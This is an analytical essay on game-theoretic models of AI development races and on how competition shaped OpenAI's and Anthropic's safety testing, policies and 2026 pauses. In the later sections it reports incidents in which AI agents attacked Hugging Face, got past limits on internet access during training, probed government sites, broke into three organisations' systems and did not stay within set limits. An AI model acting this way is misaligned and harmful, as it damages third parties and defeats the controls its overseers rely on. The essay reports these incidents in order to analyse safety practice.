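These models assume that teams calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other participant to develop a technology.

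In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so neither player knew when the game would end. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the rounds paid.

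The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose Unsafe about 58% of the time from the second round on. The share was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10% and about 56% in each of the other two groups. Unsafe was often a poor choice. Two players who always chose Safe could each expect to earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe in the group with a maximum risk of 90% could each expect fewer than 7.

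Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also asked participants to choose between gambles beforehand, and a taste for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe. They then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if their opponent had just done so.

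The paper also reports that players who fell behind chose Unsafe more often, which is the finding in its title. The evidence is weak. The effect appears when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and only barely. The pattern reversed when a player had just chosen Unsafe: players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that ignores how position combines with previous choices, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players who often choose Unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from habit.

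The rules also gave followers a reason to gamble that real developers might not have. A player who was behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up, whereas an AI disaster could harm a company that never took the lead. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The results give some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but much less to the idea that followers are its main source.

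### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues assume the race has a single finish line. If developers expect to keep competing year after year, finishing second in one round matters less, so they have less reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about fighter jets. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on the next generation of jets, because having a slightly worse one is not a catastrophe. However, Askell and colleagues note that races without a finish line tend to end with one company in a dominant position, and companies that expect this are racing toward a finish line after all.

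The models also assume that safety always slows developers down. In Armstrong's score, each additional point of safety lowers capability by exactly one point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes safety as "a tax on capability" and lets governments choose only between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Real developers can choose among many precautions, and some may save a company more than they cost by preventing lawsuits or damage to its reputation, so it will keep them even when a rival is close.

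Making a technology safer does not always make a race safer. Stafford and his co-authors find that countries may respond by using more powerful versions of the technology sooner, much as some drivers go faster in safer cars. Small safety improvements can therefore raise the total risk, while larger ones lower it. They also find that improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile rivals already take large risks and have less room to increase them.

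The formula also assumes that every team weighs risks and rewards in the same way. Askell and colleagues doubt that companies care only about profit, since their leaders and employees also care about avoiding harm to others. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. A laboratory whose staff would refuse to release a dangerous model could stay more careful than the formula implies, even with a rival close behind.

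Each team in Armstrong's model chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little more in response to the others. A gradual process would also give developers chances to stop. They could restore precautions after an accident, or slow down and see whether the rival does the same. Participants in the experiment chose again every round, and many copied their opponent, including when the opponent chose Safe. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't allow for such responses, but some newer models do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, companies can agree to slow down and then watch for cheating.

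## Why might rivals keep racing when both would rather slow down?

Unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, real developers can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, so each might hold back for as long as the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, examines when profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them.

### Two firms and a rising safety line

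Two firms each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing flat out), and can change it at any time. A safety line marks the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises steadily as alignment research advances and institutions prepare, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Below the line, there is no risk of disaster. Once the more capable firm crosses it, both firms face a constant risk of disaster, which grows as that firm moves further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm is pacing when its capability rises exactly as fast as the line.

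Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose a firm moving at full speed makes its own profits grow at a rate of 2 per period and its rival's shrink at a rate of 1, and the safety line rises at half of full speed. Which outcomes can last then depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the firms race.

- **Hazard below 0.5: only racing lasts.** If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1 from its own extra speed and loses 0.5 to its rival's. The net gain of 0.5 outweighs the danger, so both prefer the race.
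- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1: either racing or pacing can last.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too.
- **Hazard above 1: unconditional racing no longer lasts.** A firm that gets ahead and slows down gives up growth of 1, which is now worth less than the safety it gains, even if its rival never slows.

In general:

lower boundary = (1 − safety speed) × (effect of own progress − effect of rival's progress)

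upper boundary = (1 − safety speed) × effect of own progress

Rivals may keep racing in the middle range of hazards, where slowing down helps a firm only if its rival does the same. At a hazard of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate, two level firms each expect a payoff of 0.400 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever, so both would gain about 16% by slowing down together. But if a firm that is slightly ahead slows down alone, and its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing has no reason to accept it.

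Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the line rose at 0.9 of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing would gain the firms little. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain stable no matter how close safety progress comes to full speed. Patience also favours pacing, because a long race creates greater hazards later, and impatient firms give those less weight.

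In this framework, a firm that pauses above the safety line still runs a risk until safety catches up. Pausing is worthwhile if the firm is only slightly above the line, but if it is far above, pausing means a long period of danger with no growth, so the leader keeps racing. A sprint that outruns safety can therefore remove the leader's own reason to slow down afterwards, which undermines a plan to race first and be careful later.

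Pacing also means the leader loses its lead. In the pacing strategy that the paper analyses, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both move up with the line. Amodei wants democracies to pace and to keep as large a lead as possible, but in this model the leader secures restraint by letting its rival catch up.

### Hidden models and slow news

Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* captures this by adding a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that has promised to slow down can then race in secret. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm has a lead it will keep.

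Whether pacing survives depends on how long a firm can race in secret. With the same numbers as before and a hazard that stays at 0.9 anywhere above the line, the paper's formula limits that time to about 0.6 periods, where a period is the time a racing firm needs to gain one point of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 periods, so when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even brief secrecy ruins it. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can last however long the racing stays secret, and below 0.5 it fails even if the racing is detected immediately.

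The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside them and track unreleased models. It also assumes that an unreleased model endangers nobody. If a model can escape or do damage during internal use, secrecy increases danger as well as mistrust.

The same economists had studied slow news in a harsher setting two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

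*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing new capability, so it ends when development stops. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither races to ruin, because at some level of capability the danger outweighs what a firm could gain by going on alone. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

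If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the paper's worked example, two racing firms would meet disaster after one period on average, but racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes makes stopping worthwhile.

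A milder problem remains when each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped. Each would like to stop second and finish slightly ahead, so both hold out in what economists call a war of attrition. But the advantage from holding out lasts only until the news arrives, while the danger of delay affects both firms. With fast monitoring, they continue past the stopping point for only a short time on average.

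Mistrust does more damage than slow news in this example. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two periods on average, the paper's formulas divide the possibilities as follows:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either race until disaster or stop together on an agreed date |
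| Above about 17% | Gain by stopping first, without waiting for proof |

When trust is low, better monitoring can make it harder for rivals to stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of whether the rival has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because continuing in order to check on the rival would be dangerous. If the news takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 periods, checking becomes safe enough to tempt both firms, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the news arrives faster still. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's case, the problem is that firms can find out whether a rival has kept its word, but not quickly enough.

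The low trust thresholds depend on the large gap between 10 and 1.2. Firms that saw less danger, or a larger prize for leading, would need to trust each other more.

### Does a greater danger make rivals stop?

In both of these models, a higher hazard favours restraint. By contrast, Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race.

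Take two countries that could each deploy AGI. Suppose that it is worth 30 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other, that deploying it costs 10, and that it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 100. These numbers are invented, but the sums follow Tan's formulas:

- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20.

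Deploying first loses 6, but letting the rival deploy loses 20, so each country hurries to go first. If the disaster were ten times worse, deploying first would lose 186 and letting the rival deploy would lose 200. The difference is still 14, because the disaster does the same harm to each country whoever causes it. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which a country deploys at an expected loss. This range widens as the disaster gets worse, because more deployments carry an expected loss and countries still go ahead with them.

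The comparison leaves out the case where neither country deploys, which gives both zero, a better result than −6 or −20. Tan can ignore this case because he assumes that a race is already under way and that if one country holds back, its rival will still deploy an equally dangerous system. He contrasts his result with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the countries decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Nuclear deterrence similarly differs from Tan's race because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war, so a worse war makes it more cautious.

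The cancellation therefore shows how a country behaves if it is sure that its rival will go ahead, but not that the rival will do so. The size of the disaster matters again if holding back might persuade the rival to hold back too, or give both countries more time for safety research.

Tan's model bears most directly on the safer-hands argument. Suppose one country believes its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30% chance. If a disaster means a loss of 100, deploying first is still worth −6, but letting the rival deploy is now worth −30. The advantage of going first has grown from 14 to 24, and it grows to 114 if a disaster means a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". The more a government fears a disaster and trusts its own engineers, the more willing it is to deploy a system it knows is dangerous.

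That partly supports the self-undermining argument. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so a country that deploys earlier because it trusts its own care gives up some of that safety. Each country can believe it is the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. But a country that really is safer can still pass the break-even test if deploying early reduces its safety only slightly.

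Two changes to the payoffs would prevent the cancellation. One is a penalty that falls only on the country or company that deploys an uncertified system, which would discourage going first. The other is sharing the prize, since nobody would gain by being first if it were split equally. Tan concedes that the penalty needed to match a global catastrophe would be larger than anyone could pay.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard sprints

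*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* puts the third possibility back. Two countries each choose once between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins. Four quantities determine what they do:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing costs nothing to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth minus that cost
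- technological uncertainty, which determines how far luck can overturn a lead.

The paper names four outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause without needing any assurance. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, both pause if each is confident that the other will, and race otherwise. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The table shows how the outcome depends on how bad it would be to lose control. It uses the paper's formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part.

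| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Cost below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Cost below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a small lead, the leader will pause only if the laggard does, because it could lose the race by pausing alone. With a large lead, it can pause even if the laggard sprints. At a cost of 2, for instance, a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses while the laggard sprints. The leader's chance of winning falls to 62%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, since only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. This agrees with Amodei's claim that a comfortable lead gives the leader room to be careful. But pausing also makes the leader much more likely to lose, so it has to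 fear a catastrophe more than it fears losing.

A lead makes the country that is behind less willing to slow down. Two evenly matched countries that trust each other can both pause once the cost reaches 1.6, but a country with a 12% chance of winning refuses to pause until the cost reaches 3.6. It is so unlikely to win a careful race that it gives up little by taking risks. American policy aims for a lead, which would make it easier for the United States to be cautious but make China less likely to be, if China is racing at all.

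The winner's advantage matters too. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, two evenly matched countries that trusted each other could pause at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would move the world towards a pause. Its evidence is mainly expert statements, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. None of this shows how Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against an American victory, and the model depends on both countries' views.

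### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative figures for how much faster rivals go than they would under an agreement, which none of these models measures. In the paper's model, three laboratories go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Any catastrophe destroys what all three have built, and reaching the end of the period early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

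| | Three laboratories racing | One rule for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The figures in the racing column are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the contest until laboratories choose to spend 50%. The model then calculates what they would do under a rule that maximises their joint value. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, this rule lowers it to about 4%. A milder rule that delayed arrival by at most a year would cut the original 75% to 47%.

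To see why the laboratories go so fast, Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before they accepted it. A laboratory in the race would require a cut of 8.3 percentage points, while the three acting together would accept 0.25. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from wanting profits sooner, 0.5 from each laboratory ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

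How much racing adds to the danger depends on what else is removed. Ending the race alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If the laboratories keep racing but take full account of the danger they create, it falls to 33%. Racing and failing to account fully for the danger multiply each other's effects, so removing either one helps a great deal.

One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. The rivals slow down less than the first laboratory, but they don't speed up to exploit the gap, which opponents of a unilateral slowdown often fear.

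Requiring more spending on safety has a similar weakness. In Gan's model, if every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan argues that the White House accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would likewise lower the risk without slowing the race, because it calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

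In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the agreed pace if each published its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. This is awkward for anyone who wants America to lead, since the prospect of a lead is what makes the laboratories hurry. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would also receive the published findings.

### Where the models disagree

The models give different answers to a practical question: what does one side achieve by slowing down alone?

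| Model | Whose system creates the danger | Effect of slowing down alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The most capable one | None between level firms, unless the rival responds |
| *Racing to Ruin* | The one still advancing the frontier | A willing rival stops once it finds out |
| Tan | The first one deployed | None, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system |
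| Gan | Every laboratory's | About a quarter of the benefit of a rule for all |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* | The winner's | Risk falls from 15% to about 6% if the leader is far ahead |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the rival's response. Tan's model fixes that response, so restraint is pointless. In Gan's model, laboratories choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down, and they race even at a 75% chance of catastrophe. Firms that can watch each other and change speed have a reason to hold back when the danger is high. Gan's laboratories also count only a third of the hazard they add, whereas a leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* controls the whole hazard as long as it stays ahead.

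All five models support the claim that rivals can end up going faster than either would choose, and so take risks they would avoid under an agreement. They are less informative about the safety gap between rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, *Racing to Ruin* and Gan's model, the firms are equally careful, so the danger is the same whichever one leads. These three models can show that racing raises total risk, but not that it erodes one side's safety advantage over the other.

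The argument that racing undermines itself looks strongest where the danger is moderate and the rivals are close. In that case, each side races only because it expects the other to, and the race destroys safety that both wanted. The argument looks weaker where the danger is low enough that both sides would race even if they fully trusted each other, because they would not see any agreement as an improvement on racing. But they are counting only their own losses, and a catastrophe would also harm people with no stake in either firm. The argument also weakens when a leader is so far ahead that it would pause whatever its rival did.

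## Has competition shortened safety testing at American laboratories?

Formal models predict that developers drop precautions when a rival is close. The best-known evidence that an American laboratory has done so comes from an April 2025 Financial Times investigation of OpenAI.

Eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, told a newspaper that they now had just days to examine a new model, down from several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the company was also spending less time and fewer resources on reducing risks. All three accounts attribute the change to OpenAI's wish to stay competitive.

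If those figures measure the same thing, testing time fell by more than 95%. They may not, because software can now run some tests that experts once did by hand, and a model that slightly improves on its predecessor may need less new testing. But the complaints came from testers, who knew what the work required, and one who was still testing models called the new schedule reckless. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from one Financial Times investigation, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and the other outlets that carried the story were repeating.

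When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. A former employee told the newsletter that OpenAI kept its safety procedures so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Individual testers may therefore have seen only part of the testing.

Similar complaints had come from inside OpenAI a year earlier. Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

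A lab can test less often without being careless. Anthropic originally planned to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and then changed the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, and admits that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company's stated reason had nothing to do with rivals, and testing less often may well have improved the tests, though a critic could call the change a relaxation.

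### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Within days of the Financial Times report, OpenAI changed its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

The April 2025 framework also covers the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it:

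- confirms that the rival has really done this
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
- remains more protective than the rival.

Staying more protective than a rival preserves OpenAI's safety advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be the more careful company. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

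Anthropic had made a firmer promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy required certain safeguards for each level of capability. If Anthropic could not put them in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on the company's competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

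| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
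| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and less careful, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The policy does not include the case in the last row, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers will take the least care. Anthropic's promise to delay ends when the company stops believing it has a significant lead, and it does not say how many months make a lead significant.

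The commitments would also do little if every company copied them. If two laboratories were level and neither could show that its models were safe, both could go ahead without breaking a promise. Neither would have a lead that required it to delay, or strong safety measures that the other had to match.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet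 arisen". Its argument also assumes that rivals would ignore a pause, but in Gan's model, laboratories slow down somewhat when one of them does.

The old promise may always have mattered less to its designers than to the public. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped shape the original policy, says that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wanted to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But such a commitment is useful only if it still binds when a rival is close, and the new promise stops binding at that point.

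In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the report. It also needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

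Anthropic's rewrite removed a promise to stop, and competition was a stated reason, but it did not shorten any test. Whether Anthropic became less careful depends on what it did afterwards.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the company was holding back its strongest model, Mythos, when it rewrote the policy. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected partners had a preview from April, so the delay until June applied only to general release. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Amodei gave the delay as an example of putting safety first.

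If Amodei is right, this is a clear case of a company using its lead to take more care. It also fits the theory that care depends on being ahead, since Anthropic had a lead of several months. But Amodei was defending his company against critics, and he is the source for both the delay and what Anthropic lost by it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic has lost a good deal through its safety decisions, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

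OpenAI's pauses followed incidents involving its agents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped for two weeks part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent got past the limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported that month in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents.

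Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Of these steps, this is the strongest evidence against the claim that competition overrides testing, because OpenAI gave up a release that its customers and rivals were expecting soon. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue the model would have earned. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) adds that Sam Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with a public share sale, amid mounting safety concerns.

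Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks over the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell, so moving them had a real cost, which Anthropic has not quantified.

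These pauses show that American laboratories will stop even with a rival close behind, but not that they had tested enough beforehand. A company that tests thoroughly should find most dangerous behaviour before its models reach other people's computers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses in Fortune but asked for predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The two companies also paused at about the same time, which probably made stopping easier because neither was losing ground to its main rival.

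In Anthropic's most recent step, Amodei announced on November 30 that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay of at least six weeks did not follow an incident, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he described it as a precaution. He said the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

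It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect its model from theft. Better protection against theft makes a model safer, but it also preserves the company's lead, so not all of the delay was a sacrifice. The shares rose on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

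Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, though in the same essay he recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rivals have no such rule, so the gap is some indication of how cautious the company thinks it can be on its own. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and may lengthen it.

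### Outside evaluators

Both companies also agreed to let outside evaluators examine their work. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, after the attack on Hugging Face and a summer in which AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, receive access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. They cannot see customers' data, legal material or details of how the models are built. METR may publish what it finds, but Anthropic can ask it to black out information in those categories.

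Thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because both have commercial secrets to protect. METR, one of the evaluators, still published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with AI's help, which is not reassuring for a company that wants to slow down.

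OpenAI made its commitment after Anthropic made its own, an example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which developers copy or exceed one another's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes this to recruiting. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

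Competition for staff and reputation can therefore improve safety, while competition for customers weakens it. The two companies matched each other on outside evaluators when both were under public scrutiny, and the commitment did not require either to delay a model's release.

### What outsiders cannot check

No American laboratory publishes comparable testing times for its models. A useful record would show, for each model, when testers first received it, when it was released, how many people tested it and which problems were still unsolved at launch. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's testing times recovered after 2025, or whether Anthropic and Google give their testers more time than OpenAI does.

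Decisions to release are just as hard to examine. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Under its policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision about its risk reports. The public may hear that a company shelved a model but never learn that it released another despite its testers' doubts. The public record of 2026 may therefore make the laboratories look more careful than they were, though it could also omit delays that nobody announced.

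Tech Trenches raises the same problem about pauses, arguing that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. That was a fair description of earlier pauses, but METR's staff may now be able to check some of these dates, depending on what Anthropic shows them and lets them publish.

### Which rivals cause the pressure?

Even where competition did reduce care, the competition was not necessarily with China. Accounts of OpenAI's shorter tests disagree about which rivals it wanted to stay ahead of. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly names the makers of open-weight models, particularly the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were summarising the same investigation, so they may have picked different names from it or supplied their own.

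Anthropic's February 2026 policy refers to "competitors" and names no country as a reason for going faster. It mentions that powerful states might steal Anthropic's models. "Competitors" could include a Chinese laboratory, but City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* took the word to mean an American one.

Earlier versions of the policy also allowed exceptions, but narrower ones. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By late 2024, a footnote let the company consider lowering its safeguards if any frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026, Anthropic no longer had to keep its promise to delay if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

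Staff who complain tend to blame the companies themselves. Leike blamed a focus on products. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day.

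Customers and investors also put pressure on laboratories. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, and neither had a long-term contract. The company plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. According to NDTV Profit, much of its infrastructure cost is fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. This makes delaying a model riskier for Anthropic than for a company without such fixed costs.

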